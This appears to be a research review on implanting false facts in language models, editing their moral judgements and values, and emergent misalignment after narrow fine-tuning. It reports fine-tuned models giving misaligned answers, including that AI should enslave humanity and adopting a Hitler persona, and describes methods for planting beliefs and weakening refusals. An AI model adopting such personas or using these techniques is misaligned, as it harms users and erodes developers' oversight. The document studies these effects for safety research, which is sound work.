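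Facts taught through documents also mostly survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, while prompted models often abandoned the facts. Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues tested six implanted facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of the methods for extending its reasoning consistently reduced belief in the facts. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F, the implanted temperature.

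The implanted beliefs were weakest for the egregious facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Belief in the other grades of fact also fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But search results supporting the false claim raised the original model's belief in it by about as much, so this test may measure trust in search results more than depth of belief.

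#### Signs inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate 200 true and false statements on general subjects, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either document training or prompting, the probe tended to classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is deep, because prompted beliefs also pass it and the model abandons them when challenged.

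In a stricter test, researchers looked for any direction in the activations that distinguished the false claims from true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts. They missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it, but only when the model had learned them from documents. A probe's flagging a claim as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the generated documents use words of surprise far more often than web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that.

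### What makes the fact spread

Facts spread much further when the training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the universe context. Models trained on more varied documents did much better on tests of wider use of the fact, but their answers to direct questions barely changed.

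The size of the weight change seems to matter less. Rank-1 LoRA matrices, the smallest possible, implanted beliefs poorly after one pass through the documents and well after ten. ROME also writes a rank-1 matrix, so its poor propagation probably doesn't come from the low rank alone. The comparison is loose, because LoRA normally adds matrices in many layers and ROME edits only one. AlphaEdit did not consistently improve when given many rewordings of each claim.

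Facts taught through documents also carried over to other languages. Models trained only on English documents gave the implanted answer about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. By contrast, most of the weight edits that Qin and colleagues tested did not carry over between English and Chinese.

A false fact's plausibility affects how well it can be implanted under every method. On most measures, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions explained close to 60% of the variation in success between facts. Across several model families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

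### Damage beyond the subject

Training on one false fact can also affect unrelated knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether each of 24 real things and 24 fictional things was real or fictional. They then subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real ones. After document training on a single fact, models lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones such as "the Ondari River". Their scores on three tests of general ability stayed within noise of the original's.

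The training did not make the models accept every false claim, though. Sutradhar and Roger also decoded activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". A model trained on one false fact still produced these terms internally when it processed other false facts. Sutradhar and Roger used smaller models than the Llama model in most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, and trained them on 10,000 documents per fact, so the size of the damage may differ with other models or training setups.

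Their main aim was to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained one model on documents about many facts, with each fact stated in a prompt before its document, and then gave the model new facts in the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When challenged, the model still abandoned the new facts more often than models trained on the single fact did. Prompting is therefore weak partly because of how earlier training taught the model to treat its prompt.

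### The reversal curse

Language models have a well-known difficulty recalling facts in the reverse of the order they were trained on. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people. Some sentences gave the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others gave the name first. For facts learned with the description first, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but its accuracy was only 0.1% when it was given the name and had to supply the description. For facts learned with the name first, a question that gave the description made the right name no more probable than a random one.

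This may be because a sentence that gives $A$ and then $B$ trains the model to raise $P(B \mid A)$, while the reversed question depends on $P(A \mid B)$, which does not appear in the loss. The models could reverse a fact placed in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. Thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, because all of them kept the original order. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time.

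In one experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested behaviour instead of facts by training Llama models on instructions to give certain answers to certain questions. The models followed an instruction more than 80% of the time if it named the question before the answer, but less than 7% of the time if it named the answer first. These arbitrary pairings are very different from moral rules, but the results suggest that the limit comes from how training works and applies to more than statements about the world.

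Later research has shown that this limit depends on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reversal by also training on text in reverse order while keeping names intact. A controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), attributes the failure to word order and not to a misunderstanding of the relation, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

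Some reversals should fail. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping two names is valid only if the relation is replaced by its inverse. "Alice is Bob's mother" implies that Bob is Alice's child, but not that Bob is Alice's mother. A model that learned to swap names freely would gain some propagation but also more leakage.

A large, varied set of documents probably mentions a fact in both orders, so the reversal curse may limit training on such documents less than it limits training on short statements.

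### Labelling the documents as false

Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document saying that it was false, in one version identifying exactly which parts were false. The warnings reduced the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them.

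Training the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief in every grade. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If the same holds for norms, documents that describe and condemn a bad trait could still teach it, but these experiments did not include norms.

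### Comparing a norm with a fact

How far a fact spreads depends heavily on how the model learned it. A trait trained into a model through thousands of varied texts may well spread further than a fact written into one layer with ROME, but a fact taught through the same number of texts probably would too. To compare norms and facts fairly, researchers have to teach both in the same way.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes two relevant experiments. In the first, researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect on the models' opinions was weaker on questions further from politics, but the training still changed behaviour on a task that tested for gender bias. In the second, they trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on direct questions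 but not their behaviour on downstream tasks. The paper concludes that stated preferences affect actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts do. But the experiments also differed in format and subject, and either difference could account for the result. Slocum and colleagues found that facts taught through documents did affect downstream tasks, though the facts were directly useful for those tasks.

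The training method also matters when the norm stays the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) taught one model compassion towards animals through documents and another through examples of instructions and responses. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the other scored 40%. Training on conversations therefore doesn't always spread a norm further than training on documents.

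For a fair comparison, the norm and the fact should both be taught through documents, with the same number and variety of documents and the same share of ordinary web text. The norm and the fact should also be equally plausible, because a norm that the model already partly follows may spread more easily than a fact that contradicts basic physics.

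## Editing a moral judgement with tools made for facts

The closest existing test of norms against facts applies fact-editing tools to moral judgements. Ripa and Davies modelled their dataset, CounterMoral, on CounterFact, the set of factual edits that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. CounterMoral replaces the subject, relation and object with an action, a verb and a judgement.

### Twelve hundred new verdicts

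Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write the dataset. The model first listed 30 broad actions under each of four ethical theories: deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by their effects on well-being), virtue ethics (by the character they express) and care ethics (by how they serve relationships and people's needs). It then expanded each broad action into ten specific ones. "Telling the truth", for example, can become "being transparent in business dealings". For every action, it also supplied a verb, a likely judgement and an unlikely judgement, and the unlikely judgement became the target of the edit. The dataset has about 1,200 edits for specific actions and 120 for broad ones.

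Some of these edits have more moral content than others. One changes "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "demonstrates self-incrimination", which at least changes how the act looks. Another says that funding wildlife conservation protects tourism instead of biodiversity, which a person could accept without changing any moral view.

The experiments tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning were the baselines, and the other three methods were ROME, SERAC and IKE. SERAC leaves the model unchanged and adds a second model, along with a classifier that sends it the questions it classifies as within the edit's scope. IKE puts worked examples of the edit in the prompt.

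Each edit comes with ten rewordings of the action ("shoplifting from a retail outlet" for "stealing from a store"), ten rewordings of the verb ("is considered" for "is seen as") and ten neighbouring actions that should keep the old judgement. The table pools the results for specific actions across the four theories. The first three columns of scores show how often the model's top prediction was the new judgement. The last column shows the average change in probability for the neighbouring actions, where lower is better.

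| Method | Edited sentence | Reworded action | Reworded verb | Change in neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

Making many edits at once hardly changed the pattern. With 300 simultaneous MEMIT edits per theory, the model scored 0.26 on reworded actions and 0.80 on reworded verbs.

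### Why ROME misses reworded actions

ROME's update responds to the key at the last token of the edited phrase. In "Stealing from a store is seen as", that token is "store". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its computation at "store" cannot depend on the verb that follows. Changing that verb therefore leaves the key unchanged, and the edited layer produces the new value in full. "Pilfering items from a shop" produces a different key, so the update has less effect. Ripa and Davies give broadly the same explanation, that the reworded prompts no longer contain the subject that ROME edited.

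Edits to facts about named things mostly still work when the question is reworded, because a reworded question about the Eiffel Tower usually still contains "Eiffel Tower". In RippleEdits, the weight editors did well even when the question used another name for the subject. But an action has no standard name, and people can describe shoplifting in dozens of ways. A purely factual edit about an action, such as how long it takes to boil an egg, might well fail on rewordings too.

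The model's age also matters. On broad actions, ROME scored 0.47 for reworded actions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.30 in GPT-2 XL. Scores for reworded verbs were almost equal (0.81 and 0.83). Perhaps the larger model represents different descriptions of the same act more similarly. If so, the gap between reworded verbs and reworded actions could be even smaller in current models, but Ripa and Davies did not test a larger model.

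### Rewording is not implication

A model only has to treat "stealing from a store" and "shoplifting" as synonyms to carry a verdict from one to the other. Working out a consequence takes more than recognizing synonyms. For example, if telling the truth is naive, then being transparent in business dealings is presumably naive too, although the two phrases mean different things.

CounterMoral could be used to test whether editing a broad moral judgement changes the model's judgements of specific cases, because it includes ten specific actions generated from each broad one. However, Ripa and Davies edited the broad and specific actions separately and scored each edit only on its own rewordings and neighbours. The specific actions would need sorting before such a test, because those generated from "keeping promises" can include failing to keep one, which calls for the opposite verdict.

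The test of neighbours is weaker than its near-perfect scores suggest. Ripa and Davies first checked whether the model's answers about neighbouring actions stayed the same, and every method scored perfectly. They then switched to measuring how much the probabilities changed, which at least showed differences between the methods.

A tiny change could mean that the edit left the neighbouring judgements intact, or that GPT-2 XL gave the expected judgement almost no probability before the edit, so that it could hardly fall. One of the paper's own checks points to the second explanation. It subtracted the probability of each new judgement from that of the old one before editing. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarian edits, slightly positive for deontological ones, and close to zero with little variation for care and virtue ethics. The changes in neighbours follow nearly the same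 order. They are largest for utilitarian edits (up to 0.0074, with IKE) and round to zero for every method in care ethics. The near-zero differences also suggest that many of the edits in care and virtue ethics did not overturn a judgement that the model clearly favoured.

LoRA's high scores could therefore be misleading. If LoRA had taught the model to predict "creativity" after any action followed by "shows", it would score perfectly on every rewording, and a neighbour test this insensitive might not reveal the damage.

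### Are moral judgements stored differently?

Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did best because moral reasoning is "more distributed" across a model's parameters than factual knowledge. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment gives it little support.

Ripa and Davies did not run the five methods on factual edits under the same conditions, and LoRA might beat ROME there too. In the model's calculations, LoRA's added matrices amount to a weight change like ROME's, usually made in more places, although Ripa and Davies contrast changing the original weights with using an external mechanism such as LoRA. They used ROME's default layer for every edit and skipped the step in which Meng and colleagues trace an answer to particular layers. That step could have provided direct evidence about where moral judgements are stored.

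A better comparison would pair each moral edit with a non-moral edit about the same action. One edit could change "stealing from a store is seen as criminal", and the other could change how many minutes stealing from a store takes. If ROME failed equally often on rewordings of both, the failures would come from the way language describes actions, and not from morality.

### Editing what an agent would do

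In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used newer models and tested whether edits spread well beyond rewordings. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to a doctor's dilemma about euthanasia. Some edits change the verdict on an act, as in CounterMoral. Others change what the model would do in a situation, such as whether it gives teammates credit for a group project or exaggerates its own part. The researchers made edits towards both better and worse conduct. They call the edited systems agents, but all the tests are in text, so they measure what a model says it would do.

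The paper measured the model's "moral accuracy" across many scenarios after a single edit. Both ROME and a form of fine-tuning shifted it, extensively according to the paper. Judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to edit, and those about duties under deontology were the hardest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the edits changed other moral answers without much general damage.

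By the paper's own definition, this spread is a failure. Its formal objective requires the edited model $f^*$ to match the original $f$ on every input outside the edit:

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \notin \mathcal X_{\mathcal E}.$$

Yet Huang, Tan and colleagues present the wider shift as a capability that could make a model more ethical but would be dangerous if misused. If an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also changed where the model placed other monuments, that would be an error. But someone who edits one moral judgement may want others to change too, so the same result can count as propagation or leakage depending on the editor's aim.

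The shift could also have occurred because the edit taught the model to repeat one answer. The benchmark balances its labels, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50% on a dataset with two possible verdicts. This would lower the model's accuracy without giving it worse values. The knowledge tests might miss this because they require different kinds of answer. Installing an arbitrary non-moral answer in the same question format would show how much of the shift comes from the format alone.

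In the same experiments, Huang, Tan and colleagues found that changing the weights generally worked better than prompting for editing moral behaviour. This reverses the result for facts in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, where several of the same researchers found that editing through the prompt was the only method that improved generalisation more than marginally.

Refusal probably explains part of the difference. On commercial models, prompts that pushed towards good conduct worked much better than prompts that pushed towards harm, and newer models resisted harmful prompts more. A safety-trained model can refuse an instruction in its prompt, but a weight edit can change that tendency to refuse. Prompting may have done well on GPT-2 XL because the model had no safety training and CounterMoral's edits are mostly odd rather than harmful. A comparison between norms and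 facts that relies on prompts therefore partly measures how readily the model complies with the edit.

### Editing the neurons behind a value

A value applies to far more situations than a single verdict does, so an editor has to find something in the model that is involved in many of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this with individual neurons in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, changes activations while the model runs, without changing its weights.

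They use the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include achievement, power, security and benevolence. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as power and benevolence, conflict.

For each value, NeVA trains a probe on example texts to find a direction $w$ in the model's activations that goes with expressing the value. Each neuron $k$ in an MLP adds a fixed vector $v_k$ to the model's internal state, multiplied by the neuron's current activation $m_k$. NeVA computes $s_k = \cos(v_k, w)$ and selects the neurons whose vectors point most strongly along or against the value, typically 3% of those in each of 16 middle layers of Llama 3. It then replaces each selected activation with

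$$m_k' = m_k\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(m_k)\,\operatorname{sign}(s_k)\,\beta\big).$$

With the usual setting of $\beta = 0.9$, contributions towards the value grow by 90% and contributions against it shrink by 90%. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

The tests use 100 requests for advice per value, such as whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm instead of making a career change that excites her. Another model judges whether each answer favours the value, and an answer that weighs both sides does not count as favouring it. The unedited model favoured achievement in 6% of answers. A steering-vector method called ConVA raised this to 28%, and NeVA raised it to 52%.

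Yang and colleagues also measured what happened to the other nine values. For a value $j$ measured after an edit aimed at value $i$, their leakage ratio is

$$\frac{\max(\text{rise in } j \text{ when } i \text{ is the target},\ 0)}{\text{rise in } j \text{ when } j \text{ is the target}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that $j$ rose as much when the method targeted another value as when it targeted $j$. The average over all pairs was 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA. NeVA's side effects stayed mostly within groups of related values, while ConVA's spread across groups.

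However, NeVA's lower ratio may reflect its larger intended changes, which form the denominator, rather than smaller changes to other values. Targeting achievement raises it by 22 points with ConVA and by 46 with NeVA. At each method's average ratio, achievement would rise by about 15 points as a side effect of ConVA's edits to other values and by about 18 points as a side effect of NeVA's. NeVA has smaller side effects relative to its strength, which is useful if its strength can be reduced to match ConVA's, but a fair test would compare the two methods at equal strength.

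The measure also counts every rise in another value as leakage and does not count falls. On Schwartz's theory, a model that gives more weight to achievement might reasonably give somewhat more to power and less to benevolence. Yang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that leakage between related values reflects the structure of the values themselves. Facts have no direct equivalent, since a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris.

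NeVA's results are compatible with values being spread widely through a model. The success rate for raising achievement rose from 33% to 64% as the share of edited neurons increased from 1% to 5%, though the gains slowed towards the end. But editing more neurons also makes the intervention stronger, which could also explain the increase, and no experiment applied the same procedure to a fact.

### When new knowledge changes values

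Edits to a model's knowledge can also change its norms. In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found that inserting one accurate but harmful answer with ROME made a model give more unethical answers, more so within the edited topic than across topics. But the inserted answers were replies to harmful questions, so the edit taught compliance along with information. Suresh and Hariharan provide a cleaner example, in which they weakened refusals with thousands of ordinary factual edits, although those edits may have worked by damaging the model generally.

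Training on ordinary knowledge can also shift a model's values. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, fine-tuned models on mathematics, medicine and law and found that the models' expressed values changed. This is an example of drift, the change in a trait that follows almost any training, whatever its target.

To measure drift, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each of 60 questions and had GPT-4o compare each answer with a fixed reference answer on one of four scales, such as traditional against secular-rational values or individualism against collectivism. After training on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, drift was 0.119 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.077 in the 8-billion-parameter version. If drift is the average change in the share of comparisons the model wins, these figures correspond to about 12 and 8 percentage points. Over the same training, the larger model's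 accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 52.2% to 57.7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to hidden biases in the training data. The drift could also arise because solving mathematics problems changes a model's style, for example by making its answers shorter or more definite, and the judge scores the new style as a difference in values. Chance may contribute too. The original model's drift is zero by definition, so it doesn't show how much the score would vary between two runs of the same model.

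To reduce the drift, they had a second model rewrite the training answers to express different mixtures of values, then used a search to keep the mixtures that led to high mathematics scores and low drift. This cut drift by 35% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, with almost the same gains in mathematics. Drift therefore seems to depend on how the answers are written as well as on the mathematics in them. Since the search directly rewarded low drift, some of the reduction may be specific to this way of measuring it.

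When training a model on one norm also changes its judgements about other norms, some of that change might be drift that training on anything would have caused. Telling drift from spread requires comparing the model with another copy trained for just as long on material unrelated to the norm.

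## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can change its behaviour on almost any subject. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A "misaligned" answer goes against what the developers want, such as dangerous advice or praise for dictators. Much of the research is about why training a model on one habit can change so many others.

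### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint and in a *Nature* article of January 2026. They fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article, *人工知能*, gives the main figures. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from 0% before training. One of its philosophical reflections was that AI should enslave humanity. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also showed the effect, according to Nature Asia.

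The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate also depends on how answers are judged. Betley and colleagues have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, applied these rules and a looser set of their own to the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs. They flagged 25.4% of the answers under the looser rules and 4.3% under Betley and colleagues' rules.

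Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly identical vulnerable code, but with requests in which the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause, and the reason for writing it made most of the difference.

Another control replaces the insecure code with secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) ran this control in four model families, using the eight selected questions and the 0 to 100 alignment score.

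| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, by 11 and 5 points. That part of the drop looks like drift, so only the remaining 21 and 30 points can be attributed to the insecure code.

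The security-course result does not hold in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the original result. Nadaf also cites a 2026 paper by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly failed to reproduce in open-weight models. The effect is therefore large in some models and close to noise in others.

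### Harmless-looking data

Narrow training on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *Weird Generalization* (2025), a follow-up by Betley and colleagues, reports that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to respond as if it were the 19th century, stating that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the early 1880s. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss this result in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026).

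In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect, so something about the tastes themselves caused the misalignment, not learning to give opinions.

A prompt alone can also change a model's behaviour broadly. *in context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports an experiment that put innocuous biographical details matching Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits, in a model's input. The model adopted Hitler's identity and its alignment fell substantially, although none of the details was ethical or political. The experimenters then mixed these details, marked with tags, with an equal number of untagged facts about being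 an ordinary AI. The model answered as Hitler almost every time a question carried the tags. Since no weights changed, the model's generalisation from these details to a whole character must come at least partly from what it had already learned about people.

### The persona account

Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, explain these results by what a model learns before it is trained as an assistant. To predict text written by many kinds of people, it has to represent those people, including what they know, want and tend to say. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, a training example in which the assistant answers $x$ with $y$ is evidence about that character, so training makes the Assistant more like whoever would plausibly say $y$ in reply to $x$.

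Bayes' rule gives the idea a definite form. For two candidate characters $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid x, y)}{P(B \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x, A)}{P(y \mid x, B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious programmer would leave a security hole in half of all answers and a competent, honest one would do so in 5%. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten, so six examples raise odds of one in a million to even. If the user has asked for vulnerable code to show a class, both programmers would supply it, so the odds barely change. The claim is that gradient descent affects the model in a similar way, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

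The account explains why the change reaches so many subjects, since the same character answers all the questions. It also explains the result with the birds, because a writer who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. It predicts that plain statements about the Assistant should affect behaviour, and Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues in which this kind of effect occurred. A model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of this.

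Models' internal activations provide supporting evidence. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies several features (interpretable components of a model's activations) that changed during fine-tuning on bad data and correspond to misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. In a follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI describes the link between such features and the behaviour as causal.

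The account's weakness is its flexibility. It is easier to find a character who fits a known result than to predict, for example, that a taste for recorder solos would imply malice. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete an explanation it is.

### The gradient by-product account

A rival explanation, which does not involve characters, is that fine-tuning changes some weights that also affect unrelated behaviour, and the broad change is a side effect. As with facts, training on one answer shifts any other answer with a similar gradient, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

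Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most of their experiments misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the training data fell, so it tracked how much the model had learned. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, but none meaningfully reduced the broad damage for the same amount of learning. Training shifted the activations for training questions and unrelated test questions in similar directions, and the more those activations overlapped before training, the more similar the shifts tended to be. Similarly, when a fact is edited, similarity between activations predicts which unedited facts the edit will disturb.

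Some of the broad damage may also come from forgetting, as new training overwrites earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers also produced some, which is hard to explain if the misalignment comes from the model adopting a bad character.

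### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tried to distinguish between the two accounts using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Nadaf first looked for a persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, running each response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The words of the response were identical, so any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

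Nadaf used these differences to extract, for each of four domains, a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score about 0.0008. A similar procedure for writing style gave a subspace that overlapped little with the shared persona (0.182).

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the operation is

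$$h' = h - UU^\top h.$$

Removing the persona subspace from the fine-tuned model reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona vector to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, raised its rate from zero to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept its answers coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

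These results are strong evidence about where in the model the misalignment operates, but they bear less on the dispute than they appear to, for two reasons. First, the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice, and its score for following the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have stopped the model from playing any bad adviser, which would have left no narrow lesson to spread. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from blocking the spread itself. Second, the by-product theory needs directions that existed before training and serve many subjects at once, so finding them doesn't count against it.

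More telling evidence about intent comes from Nadaf, who measured how far the first training step pushes the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code with an educational framing on 69% of the groups of prompts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common, and ordinary helpful chat pushed harder than either when Nadaf compared directions alone. So the framing matters from the start, as the persona account predicts, but most of the push has nothing to do with intent.

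The accounts also differ on what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects. Covering more subjects should strengthen the broad change in behaviour if the data is evidence about a character, but weaken it if the broad change is a by-product. Nadaf's results do not settle which prediction is right. Training on four domains at once raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together the separately trained changes did, but the effect was small, and it reversed on a measure that also counted the probability of aligned answers. Among judged answers, the four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be chance ($p = 0.15$).

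Removal was much less effective after training. Taking the subspace out of a finished misaligned model removed about 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the persona out of the weights left the disposition in place. In one of them, adding back the same dose as before restored the behaviour. All of these results come from a single model.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning changes the model's character and also damages its ability to represent distinct characters. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

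Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different people and rate 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each item ten times. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The repeatability of a character's answers to the same item fell by 75% on average across four model families after insecure code, though it also fell by 60% after secure code. Large differences between repeated ratings were much more common after insecure code. GPT-4o then gave ratings at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and item, compared with 2 combinations after secure code.

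The models had not simply broken down. None of the four families lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a lookup task with the same answer format. In Qwen3, the researchers also recorded activations for 1,000 characters and computed

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th principal direction. This counts, roughly, how many directions the characters differ along. The count was lower after insecure code than after secure code or no fine-tuning, most clearly in the last layers.

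Collapse is compatible with a change of character, and Costa and Vicente present it as an addition to that explanation. It may be a symptom rather than a cause, since nobody has prevented the collapse and checked whether misalignment still appears. Their control was secure code, but the most informative comparison would be insecure code written for a security class. If that caused the same collapse without the misalignment, it would show that collapse isn't enough to cause misalignment.

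### Training on answers the model disbelieves

The results with chemistry answers and bird names suggest that the harmfulness of the data is not the most important factor. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested another possible factor, whether the false answers in the training data contradict what the model has already learned.

Researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then make them more wrong in three rounds of rewriting. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels, from mostly right to nonsensical. They fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on each level separately. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four domains,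 misalignment was strongly correlated with how little the model had believed the training answers before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely reduced the model's general knowledge.

After the training, the models wrote wrong answers to open-ended questions but still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. But a nonsensical answer differs from a slightly wrong one in many ways besides being harder to believe, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of belief.

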